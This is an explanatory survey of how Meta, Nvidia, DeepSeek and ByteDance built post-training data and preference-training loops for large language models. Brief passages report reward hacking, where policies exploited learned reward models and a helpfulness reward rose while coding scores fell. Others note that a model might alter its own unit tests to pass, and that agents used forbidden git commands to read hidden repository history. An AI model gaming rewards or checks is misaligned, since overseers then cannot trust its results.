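Meta began its work on code by branching a copy of the model off the main pre-training run. It trained this copy on another trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code, then post-trained it with a similar recipe and mostly coding data. Annotators used the resulting code expert to produce better comparisons on code, and Meta also used it to generate the responses to coding prompts in rejection sampling.

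The code expert and Llama 3 together generated more than 2.7 million synthetic examples for SFT. The 8B and 70B models improved significantly when they were trained on a larger model's output. There was no larger model to generate data for the 405B model, and training it on its own output did not help. Sometimes it made the model worse. A likely reason is that unchecked output includes the model's errors, which SFT reinforces along with the correct answers.

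Meta responded by running the code and using the results as feedback:

1. Llama 3 wrote programming problems inspired by random snippets of code, which gave the problems a wide range of topics.
2. It solved each problem in a given programming language and explained its reasoning in comments.
3. A parser and a linter (a program that looks for common coding mistakes) checked the solution without running it.
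4. Llama 3 wrote unit tests, and Meta ran them with the solution in an isolated environment.
5. If a check failed, Llama 3 received the problem, the faulty code and the error messages, and tried again.

About a million dialogues passed every check, and only these went into the SFT data. Around 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. Improved models then generated better data for the next round.

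Running the code provides information beyond the model's own judgement, but the check is not fully independent because Llama 3 wrote the tests and, after a failure, could change either the code or the tests. A misinterpretation of the problem could introduce the same error into both, allowing a wrong solution to pass. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* acknowledges that the checks only approximate correctness. Meta published no scores comparing the 405B model with and without execution feedback, so the size of the gain is unknown.

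About 1.2 million more examples covered explanation, documentation and debugging, where running the code is a less informative test of quality. For example, Llama 3 would write documentation for a piece of code, then try to reproduce the code from the documentation alone. It rated the result against the original code, and Meta kept the highest-rated examples. Meta also had Llama 3 translate programs from common languages into rarer ones, such as from Python into PHP, and checked that the translations compiled and ran. Training on them significantly improved performance in the rarer languages.

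Rejection-sampled answers to coding prompts were harder to check because they often mixed prose with code fragments that could not run alone. Earlier versions of Llama 3 scored each answer, with one point available for correctness and one for style, and Meta initially kept only answers that earned both. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because this filter removed too many of the hard prompts. Meta fixed the problem by revising answers to the hardest prompts until they passed.

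For mathematics, Meta kept solutions whose final answer was right and trained reward models to find faulty intermediate steps, since a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. For tool use, it dropped rejection sampling after finding no gain on its benchmarks. Annotators instead compared or corrected individual messages, including the model's tool calls.

### Missing scores for each round

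Meta published results for the finished models but not for each of the six rounds. The 405B model scored 89.0% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and 88.6% on IFEval, compared with 90.2% and 85.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On these benchmarks, Llama 3 was competitive with the leading models of mid-2024. The scores don't show how much DPO added to SFT, or whether the sixth round was worthwhile.

Pang and colleagues repeated DPO with the likelihood term on a smaller scale, and their model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over four rounds. Doubling the data in the first round gave only 74.8%, so extra data alone doesn't explain the second round's improvement. They reused the same 7,500 or so problems in every round, which probably contributed to the shrinking gains. Meta collected new and harder prompts for each round of Llama 3, so its gains may have lasted longer.

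### Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer

Meta brought reinforcement learning back for Llama 4. Its April 2025 announcement, *The Llama 4 herd*, describes light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta had found that SFT and DPO could constrain a model too much before reinforcement learning and make it less accurate in reasoning, code and mathematics. Heavy imitation makes a model less likely to produce unusual solutions, so reinforcement learning has fewer of them to reward.

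Meta used Llama models to identify easy SFT examples and removed more than half the data. It removed 95% for Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters. During reinforcement learning, Meta alternated between training the model and using it to select prompts of medium or high difficulty. Meta applied DPO last to correct remaining problems with response quality. It reported large gains from this approach but did not report scores for each stage.

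*Muse Glimmer 30B* (October 2026) describes a 30B model for running agents on consumer hardware. Its post-training consists of SFT, on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning, in that order, with no DPO stage. Meta ran SFT for about one pass through each dataset to keep the model's outputs varied. It also collected examples from training runs of Muse Spark, the much larger teacher model, favouring later checkpoints and keeping only examples with high rewards. It removed the reward scores and any references to the teacher's identity.

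Muse Spark is also the teacher in the distillation stage. Reinforcement learning then rewards Muse Glimmer for good responses, verified answers and completed tasks. *Muse Glimmer 30B* reports that adding distillation between SFT and reinforcement learning consistently improved the final results, though Meta published no figures for the comparison.

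## Nemotron-4's synthetic data loop from weaker to stronger models

Like Meta with Llama 3 405B, Nvidia had no larger model of its own to generate training data for its 340-billion-parameter model. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how Nvidia first trained an unfinished version of the model on data from a much smaller outside model, then used that version to generate better data for the next one.

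Models generated over 98% of the data for SFT and preference training. People annotated about 20,000 examples, half for SFT and half for the reward model. Nvidia used about a million SFT examples and two preference sets of 160,000 and 300,000, so people annotated roughly 1.4% of the total. Some prompts came from real users.

### Generating prompts and dialogues

Nvidia generated synthetic prompts with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from Mistral AI with a permissive licence. Mixtral generated broad topics and then subtopics, which Nvidia combined with topics collected by people for a total of 3,000. The model then wrote questions and writing tasks about each topic and made them more detailed, because the first versions were usually very short. Nvidia used web documents to create questions about a given text, and 12,000 Python keywords and 17,000 mathematical keywords to create problems.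 It also added constraints that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs.

Nvidia mixed real requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, with its synthetic prompts. Mixtral's answers to the real requests scored lower for helpfulness than its answers to the synthetic prompts, which suggests that the synthetic prompts were easier. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later Nvidia paper, compared the two kinds of prompt as preference-training data for an 8B Llama 3 model. Training on LMSYS prompts gave higher rewards on held-out LMSYS prompts than training on synthetic ones. This result supports training on prompts that resemble the ones users will send, although the test prompts came from the same collection as the better training set.

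Nvidia turned prompts into three-turn dialogues by having a model alternate between the roles of assistant and user. It gave the simulated user an explicit personality and deleted polite phrases such as "Thank you for ..." to make the messages more like those of real users. A reward model then scored each dialogue, and Nvidia discarded those below a threshold.

### The reward model and its human labels

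The reward model was trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. About 1,000 annotators rated the responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2*). At least three people rated each response, and two more did so if the first three disagreed strongly. The researchers kept the three ratings closest to each other and removed unreliable annotators' work. The final dataset excludes about half of all annotations. On helpfulness, agreement between annotators (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) rose from 0.47 in the first collection to 0.79.

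Meta's reward models were trained on comparisons, but Nvidia's reward model predicts the five ratings directly and combines them in a weighted sum. Scores learned from comparisons are meaningful only between responses to the same prompt. With predicted ratings, Nvidia can apply one threshold to dialogues on different subjects. Rating verbosity separately also helps prevent the model from scoring responses higher just because they are longer.

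The 340B reward model picked the better response in 92.0% of cases on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o. Data quality seems to explain much of this. When Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the same Llama 3 70B base, the one trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, while the one trained on Anthropic's much larger public dataset scored 73.9%. HelpSteer2 contains almost no code, because the annotators lacked the expertise and the team filtered out prompts with code. The reward model's judgement of code therefore depends on what its base model learned in pre-training.

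To build preference pairs, Nvidia sampled responses from several intermediate models and sometimes drew several from its best one, which made harder pairs. It used reference answers or checking programs to choose the better response where it could. For the other pairs, Nvidia first had a language model compare the two responses in both orders, and kept a pair only if the judgments agreed. It later switched to the reward model, which was right on 87% of RewardBench's hard chat pairs, compared with 54% for the language model.

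### The weak-to-strong loop

Nvidia calls the procedure iterative weak-to-strong alignment, after *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studied strong models trained under weak supervision. "Weak" and "strong" refer to benchmark results, whatever the size of the model. The loop ran while pre-training was still under way:

1. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct generated dialogues and preference data.
2. Nvidia trained an intermediate checkpoint of its 340B base model on these data. The resulting assistant surpassed Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct.
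3. This new assistant replaced Mixtral as the generator and wrote better data.
4. Nvidia used the new data to train a later, stronger checkpoint of the base model.

Further rounds of data generation and refinement followed. Each round changed both the data and the base model, whereas Llama 2-Chat kept the same base model throughout.

### Why the first teacher need not be a ceiling

A base model learns how to respond to requests from a teacher's examples, but it already has knowledge from pre-training. Nvidia's first intermediate checkpoint outperformed Mixtral's base model before either had been trained to act as an assistant. It could learn the format and manner of a good answer from Mixtral and still get content right that Mixtral would have got wrong.

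Filtering also makes the training data more accurate than the teacher's unfiltered answers. Suppose a teacher answers 60% of questions correctly, and a filter removes 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Of every 100 answers, 54 right and 8 wrong remain, so 87% of the training data are correct. The filter adds information that the teacher lacked, in this case from human ratings, reference answers and checking programs.

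Theory gives this some conditional support. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong student can outperform its weak teacher by at least the amount the two disagree. According to the paper, the teacher's accuracy and calibration are a main limit, and training the student for too long makes it copy the teacher's errors. These results concern a student learning from a teacher's predictions, which is simpler than learning from filtered dialogues.

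Nvidia states that its first intermediate assistant surpassed Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, but its account of the loop gives no scores for either model. The finished Nemotron-4 340B Instruct beat Mixtral 8x22B, which is larger than the 8x7B version, on most shared benchmarks. On IFEval, it followed every instruction in a prompt 79.9% of the time, against 61.7% for Mixtral 8x22B, though it trailed on HumanEval, with 73.2% against 76.2%. But by then the model had also learned from later generators and from a reward model trained on human ratings, so the comparison is weak evidence about the first step alone.

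Nvidia credits both stronger base models and better data, but the two improved together, so it is also hard to tell how much the data contributed. Training the same checkpoint separately on data from Mixtral and on data from its successor would isolate the data's effect. The first pass is the more convincing case of a student model surpassing its teacher, but that may be mostly because Nvidia had pre-trained a better base model.

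### From code SFT to Reward-aware Preference Optimization

Nvidia split SFT into two stages because no mixture of data taught the model every coding task at once. The first stage used about 800,000 examples, all of them code. To generate these, Nvidia had models repeatedly mutate a small set of good seed problems, and a language model judged whether each new problem and solution were correct. The second stage used 200,000 examples of many kinds, including 2% from the code stage to limit forgetting.

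Nvidia then ran DPO on 160,000 preference pairs. It found that chosen responses became less likely along with rejected ones and, like Meta, added an SFT term to the loss. It kept only pairs with a high-quality chosen response. It also saw overfitting, in which a gain on one benchmark usually came with a drop on another.

Nvidia traced part of the trouble to DPO's use of nothing but the order of the two responses. Some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, yet DPO keeps pushing the two apart and so unlearns good text. Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) instead trains the policy to match the size of the gap in reward. For a chosen response c and a rejected response j:

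L_RPO = σ(b) · ln(σ(b) / σ(a)) + (1 − σ(b)) · ln((1 − σ(b)) / (1 − σ(a)))

a = β · ln(π(c|x) / π_ref(c|x)) − β · ln(π(j|x) / π_ref(j|x))

b = η · (r*(x,c) − r*(x,j))

Here a is the gap implied by the policy's probabilities, as in DPO. The gap between the reward model's scores r*, multiplied by a scale η that Nvidia set to 1, is b. The loss is the KL divergence between the preference probabilities that the two gaps imply, so it is zero when a equals b. The table compares the losses for a near-tie and for a clear difference.

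| Policy's gap (a) | DPO loss | RPO loss, reward gap 0.5 | RPO loss, reward gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

For the near-tie, RPO's loss rises again once the policy's gap passes 0.5, which pulls the gap back toward 0.5, while DPO's loss keeps falling. Sun and colleagues show that DPO is the special case of RPO in which the target gap is infinite. Replacing the KL divergence with other distance measures turns RPO into other known methods. But RPO depends on the reward model getting both the size and the direction of the gap right.

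Nvidia ran three rounds of RPO with a set of 300,000 pairs. Each round began from the previous round's checkpoint and also used it as the reference policy. Resetting the reference loosens the KL constraint. If every round matched its targets exactly with the same β, the gap relative to the original DPO model would be three times as large as after one round, the same as a single round with β cut to a third. Continuing from the previous policy had led to over-optimisation in Wolf and colleagues' PPO experiment, but Nvidia's scores mostly kept rising:

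| Benchmark | Code SFT | General SFT | DPO | RPO 1 | RPO 2 | RPO 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 6.79 | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 72.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.6 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 70.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (whole prompts, strict) | 46.4 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

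Code SFT raised HumanEval from the base model's 57.3 to 70.7. General SFT then lowered the score by 4.2 points despite the replayed code, and the model did not fully recover until the first round of RPO. HumanEval fell again in the second round, by 2.4 points, which is only four of its 164 problems. MT-Bench fell after DPO and after the last round of RPO, by 0.09 each time. Those drops are probably noise, since Sun and colleagues found that MT-Bench varied too much to separate two training sets with clearly different rewards.

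The largest late gain was 16.5 points on IFEval, in the first round of RPO. The new loss can't be credited with all of it, because Nvidia also changed the data, using nearly twice as many preference pairs and a looser quality filter. The checkable constraints in its synthetic prompts also came from the work that introduced IFEval, so the model had trained on the kinds of instruction in the test. The preference data also included GSM8K's training problems. MMLU scores hardly changed after general SFT, which suggests that preference training added little knowledge.

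### Outside teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra

Nvidia's later models relied more heavily on other developers. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes a family, known for a switch between reasoning and direct answers, that Nvidia derived from Meta's Llama 3 models. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model released in June 2026, Nvidia pre-trained its own base model but took most of the SFT responses from outside models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives these sources:

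| Domain | SFT examples | Models that wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with tools | 1.8 million | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Mathematics without tools | 1.9 million | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale |
| Competitive programming | 3.5 million | GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) |
| Hardware design code | about 1.2 million | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B |
| Tasks in a command-line terminal | about 370,000 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
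| Programs for Nvidia's graphics chips | about 100,000 | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B |
| Long research tasks in a browser | about 21,700 | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Fixing reported software bugs | not given | MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-Coder-480B (Alibaba) |
| General chat | not given | GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) |

The mathematics and programming rows alone hold over seven times as many examples as both SFT stages of Nemotron-4. Nvidia compiled and tested each program written for its graphics chips, then kept the fastest correct one. For chat, GLM-5 wrote several answers and Nvidia's reward model chose the best. Nvidia took the browser research tasks from a public set of more than 97,000, but dropped over three quarters of them because their sources' licences did not clearly allow commercial use.

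Agent trajectories, the full records of a model working through a task, needed a different kind of filter. An agent can fix a bug while working in ways that a student shouldn't copy. For the bug-fixing data, Nvidia ran a program over each trajectory that looked for:

- a valid submission at the end;
- forbidden commands in the version-control tool git, including those that fetch outside code or inspect the repository's hidden history;
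- endless cycles of editing and testing, or edits that the agent kept undoing;
- long stretches of reading and searching with few edits;
- a high rate of malformed tool calls;
- leftover debugging code in the final patch;
- edits without any test run.

These rules select for working habits, and most of them don't test whether the fix is correct. Nvidia also collected trajectories through four agent programs so that the student would not depend on any single program's conventions.

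This data supply is closer to distillation from other developers' models than to a self-improvement loop. In Nemotron-4's loop, Nvidia's own assistant generated the data after the first pass, so progress in one pass fed into the next. The quality of most of Ultra's SFT data depends instead on DeepSeek and GLM models. Ultra does learn from its own outputs later, during reinforcement learning and when it learns from specialist teachers, but the specialist for science, mathematics and code was itself first trained on solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

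That specialist again shows that a model can outperform an outside teacher. After SFT and reinforcement learning, it scored 92.5% on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, against 88.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its "High" setting. The two models scored within a point of each other on four other benchmarks, and the specialist trailed on the very difficult HLE, with 32.1% against 34.5%. Filtering for correct answers and the later reinforcement learning could both have contributed to its lead in mathematics.

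Nvidia kept this arrangement for the next generation but used different models to write the data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 rewrote the mathematics and science solutions, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the proofs, and GLM-5.2 wrote the competitive programming solutions. Super's reasoning kept improving over several passes through Kimi K3's solutions, whereas Ultra had largely stopped improving after one pass through DeepSeek's. Nvidia suspects that Kimi K3's reasoning is denser and takes a smaller model longer to learn, though the student model was also different. Nvidia still used one of its own models as a teacher at an earlier stage, when it trained Super's base model on a trillion tokens with Ultra's base model as the teacher.

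Mixing teachers can also make a model worse if it is already a good assistant. Nvidia built a small model for voice assistants and game characters on Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it and tried SFT on data from its collection before reinforcement learning. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), this helped the model reach a higher level of tool use in fewer reinforcement-learning steps, but it got worse at conversation and its answers became less concise. Nvidia blamed the diversity of the teachers and dropped the SFT stage.

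## DeepSeek-R1's alternation of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 largely on filtered output from earlier checkpoints. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the pipeline, and its revised version adds scores for the intermediate checkpoints. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), explains how DeepSeek made the data and what the training cost. DeepSeek's models also generated much of Nvidia's later training data.

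The base model is DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek started from it three times:

```
V3-Base -- RL ----------------------> R1-Zero
             R1-Zero's correct answers, rewritten = cold-start data

V3-Base -- SFT on cold-start data --> Dev1 -- RL --> Dev2
             Dev2's correct answers + general data = 800,000 examples

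V3-Base -- SFT on 800,000 examples -> Dev3 -- RL --> R1
```

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried, partly because these solutions often leave out the checking and backtracking that lead to an answer. It used a template to prompt the base model for reasoning followed by an answer, then trained it with GRPO on questions with checkable answers. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs.

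Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses per question, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong US high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over several responses raised it to 86.7%. The January 2025 preprint gave 71.0% for R1-Zero's single-response accuracy, so scores from the two versions of the paper are not interchangeable.

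The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent, and "wait" spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both accuracy and response length jumped. Some of the late rise in "wait" may therefore just reflect longer responses.

R1-Zero shows that a strong base model can reach this level without SFT, but its base model had already seen a lot of reasoning in pre-training data that included a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek also found many answers written by OpenAI models in that data's web pages, though it says it did not add them deliberately. It says this exposure enabled the base model to write plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could select.

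R1-Zero was hard to use as an assistant. It mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, its reasoning was difficult to read, and it ended with a bare answer instead of an explanation. It also fully followed only 46.6% of IFEval's prompts.

### How GRPO scores a group

For each question q, GRPO draws G responses, o₁ to o_G, from the current policy and converts their rewards into advantages:

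A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

It then updates the policy to maximise the average of this quantity over the group:

min(ρ_i · A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · D_i

ρ_i = π(o_i|q) / π_old(o_i|q)

D_i = π_ref(o_i|q) / π(o_i|q) − ln(π_ref(o_i|q) / π(o_i|q)) − 1

The ratio ρ_i is a response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old policy that generated it. Clipping limits how much a change in this ratio can increase the objective. D_i estimates the KL divergence from a reference policy.

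Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct and all 16 follow the format. If accuracy and format are worth one point each, the correct responses score 2 and the others score 1. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The format point doesn't affect these advantages because every response earned it.

DeepSeek generated responses for 16 updates at a time, so the policy could change before it trained on a given response. If a correct response has become 1.5 times as likely by then, its first term is 1.5 × 1.73, or 2.60. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, the clip would cap the term at 2.08, and the response would no longer push the policy. DeepSeek set ε to 10 for R1, so a correct response keeps its full effect until it is 11 times as likely. DeepSeek found that a low ε cut off the training signal for many tokens,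 while a very high one could make training unstable.

The KL penalty is tiny by comparison. If the reference policy gives the response the same probability as the old policy did, D_i is 0.072, and with β at 0.001 the penalty subtracts only 0.00007. DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, which let the model move far from its starting point over a full run.

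The advantages depend on how hard the question is. If only one of the 16 responses is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all are correct or all are wrong, no response differs from the mean, and the group provides no training signal about accuracy.

PPO needs a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the final reward from a partial response. That prediction is difficult for long reasoning because the model may later reverse what it has written. On a mathematics task with a 16B model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close to GRPO's performance after tuning. DeepSeek therefore chose GRPO mainly because it requires less computation and is simpler to tune.

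### Cold start

DeepSeek began the R1 pipeline with a few thousand long chains of thought. To make them, it:

1. collected thousands of varied reasoning prompts and sampled several R1-Zero responses to each;
2. kept responses with correct answers and a readable format, removing those with repetition or mixed languages;
3. had annotators rewrite some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style;
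4. used these rewrites as examples for a language model, which rewrote the rest;
5. had people check the results.

DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's existing assistant built on the same base model, translated reasoning into the language of the question and wrote a clear solution after it. For very easy problems such as 1 + 1, it wrote short chains of thought from scratch.

The rewritten reasoning uses "I", whereas R1-Zero tended to use "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek says it chose the first person because users find it more engaging. It acknowledges that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid reasoning largely reflects DeepSeek's design choices. R1's conversational style is therefore poor evidence of how a model reasons when trained by reinforcement learning alone.

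SFT on these examples turned V3-Base into Dev1, the first of three intermediate checkpoints. Another reason for this stage, according to the preprint, is that reinforcement learning directly on the base model is unstable at first.

### Reasoning RL

DeepSeek next used GRPO to train Dev1 on mathematics, code, science and logic, with the same rule-based rewards as R1-Zero. The *Nature* supplement lists about 26,000 prompts for mathematics, 17,000 for code, 22,000 for science and 15,000 for logic. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them.

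It added a language-consistency reward to stop the mixing of languages:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

The language consistency reward is the share of words in the right language, so 90 out of 100 words gives a reward of 0.9. In a test on a 7B model, language consistency declined steadily without this reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same, but coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted this loss for more readable reasoning.

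Training ran until performance on reasoning tasks levelled off, and produced Dev2.

### Rejection sampling and a fresh SFT model

Dev2 then generated several responses to each prompt in a larger set of reasoning prompts. DeepSeek kept only the correct responses, which gave about 600,000 examples. When rules could not check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

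DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, as well as program repair and web development. Many came from DeepSeek-V3's SFT data. For some general tasks, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a chain of thought before the answer, but replies to simple messages such as "hello" had none.

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
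| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

General tasks make up 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the tokens. Nearly all the examples have a single turn, and DeepSeek acknowledges that this may limit R1 in longer conversations.

DeepSeek created Dev3 by fine-tuning V3-Base, rather than Dev2, on the full set of 800,000 examples for two to three passes. It also used these examples to fine-tune six smaller Qwen and Llama models, which it released alongside R1.

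### The final RL stage

The last stage trained Dev3 for 1,700 steps to produce R1. It kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning prompts and the language-consistency reward. DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher values led to incoherent text at this stage.

DeepSeek added general prompts and preference rewards only for the last 400 steps. A helpfulness reward model scored the final answer but not the chain of thought, to reduce interference with the reasoning, and a separate safety model scored the whole response. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses, using DeepSeek-V3 rather than people to judge them. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, with the responses in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear average preference and balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses across the dataset.

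DeepSeek used preference rewards only at the end of training because longer training with them led to reward hacking. In one run of about 700 steps, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek kept this training short to avoid the problem, whereas Meta had retrained its reward models between versions of Llama 2-Chat.

### What changed at each checkpoint

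| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preference) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (preference) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
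| Codeforces (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |

The largest difference in instruction following is between R1-Zero and Dev1, which scores 25.1 points higher on IFEval. Dev1 scores 18.9 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small cold-start dataset. But Dev1 was trained from the base model, not from R1-Zero, so a few thousand examples raised AIME accuracy by more than 40 points from the base model's 15.6%.

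Reasoning RL, which used checkable rewards, then closed much of the gap in mathematics, adding 15.0 points on AIME and 15.9 on CNMO, a Chinese high-school olympiad. It did little for general helpfulness, as IFEval scores barely changed and ArenaHard fell by 3.8 points.

Dev3 gained 6.1 points on IFEval and 19.2 on Aider-Polyglot. DeepSeek credits the code-engineering data for the Aider-Polyglot gain. The 4.1-point gain on AIME is less certain because the competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

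The final stage raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.5 points and the ArenaHard score by 16.7. Both benchmarks use a GPT-4 model to judge responses. DeepSeek-V3 had judged the reward model's training pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format, so part of the ArenaHard gain may come from the similarity between the training and the test. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this stage's improvements in mathematics and code as marginal. The AIME result is consistent with that description, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than in any earlier stage.

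R1's scores on CNMO and GPQA Diamond stayed below R1-Zero's throughout the pipeline. The pipeline made the model much more useful as an assistant but somewhat worse at reasoning on these tests. The scores do not show how much the rewritten reasoning style, the language reward or a shorter reasoning run contributed to the gap.

### Reported cost

DeepSeek put the total at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per hour for an Nvidia H800 chip.

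| Part | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

R1-Zero accounts for over two thirds of the total cost, and the pipeline needed it as the source of the cold-start data. The total excludes the pre-training of V3-Base and the earlier experiments with a 30B model, so it understates the cost of building R1 from scratch.

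DeepSeek does not report how many steps the first RL stage took, but the training times allow a rough estimate. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps took 198 hours on 512 chips, and R1 took about 80 hours on the same hardware. At R1-Zero's speed, 80 hours would be about 4,200 steps. Subtracting the final stage's 1,700 steps leaves at most about 2,500 for the first, if responses were of similar length.

### Why restart from the base model

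DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the 800,000 examples, though it could have fine-tuned Dev2 instead. Meta also restarted training for each version of Llama 2-Chat and Llama 3, but its rounds mostly repeated the same stages, whereas R1's restart separates a specialised phase of training from a general one.

Dev2's RL stage used only problems with checkable answers. Continuing to train Dev2 would have kept everything it had learned, including habits unrelated to correct reasoning. A restart passes on only what appears in the selected text, so the new model learns to write Dev2's correct solutions without the mixed-language passages that DeepSeek filtered out. It also learns reasoning and general tasks together, which reduces the risk that one will overwrite the other.

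The restart also loses information. The SFT data contain only correct answers, so the new model misses whatever Dev2 learned from its incorrect ones. The data also contain nothing from problems Dev2 failed every time. Any skill the prompts don't cover has to come from the base model or be learned again, which is probably why one version of Llama 2-Chat got worse at rhyming.

In R1's case, the reasoning transferred well. Dev3 scored as high as R1-Zero on AIME, although its weights had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Dev1 is a cleaner comparison for Dev3, because both are V3-Base after SFT with the same learning-rate schedule and batch size. Dev3 scored 19.1 points higher than Dev1 on AIME, so the gain came from the larger and better dataset that Dev2 had made possible. Dev3 scored 3.3 points lower than Dev2 on SimpleQA and 5.5 lower on C-Eval, a Chinese knowledge test, but the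 final stage recovered most of both losses.

None of these checkpoints was trained further from Dev2 on the same data, so the scores don't show whether restarting was better. Restarting did take little compute, as creating the SFT data used 5,000 chip-hours, about 3% of the total.

### Four rounds of the loop in Seed1.5-VL

R1 went through rejection sampling from an RL checkpoint once. ByteDance repeated the process four times for Seed1.5-VL, a model that takes images and video as well as text, as its *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes. The first cold start used a small number of admittedly low-quality chains of thought, which the base model wrote after seeing a few hand-annotated examples. ByteDance had noticed that a better SFT model led to a better model after reinforcement learning, so it used each RL model to improve the next SFT model:

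1. It collected new, difficult prompts and ran the latest RL model on them.
2. Automatic checks kept the correct responses.
3. Text-matching rules removed endless repetition, overthinking and other unwanted patterns.
4. The remaining responses joined the data for the next SFT model, which then went through reinforcement learning.

New prompts matter in this loop because a model learns little from questions it can already answer. For image-based science and mathematics, ByteDance sampled 16 responses to each question from the SFT model and dropped questions that the model never got right or got right more than 75% of the time. The remaining questions would also be informative for GRPO-style comparisons, although ByteDance used a variant of PPO. It planned to continue the loop until it ran out of prompts and scores stopped rising.

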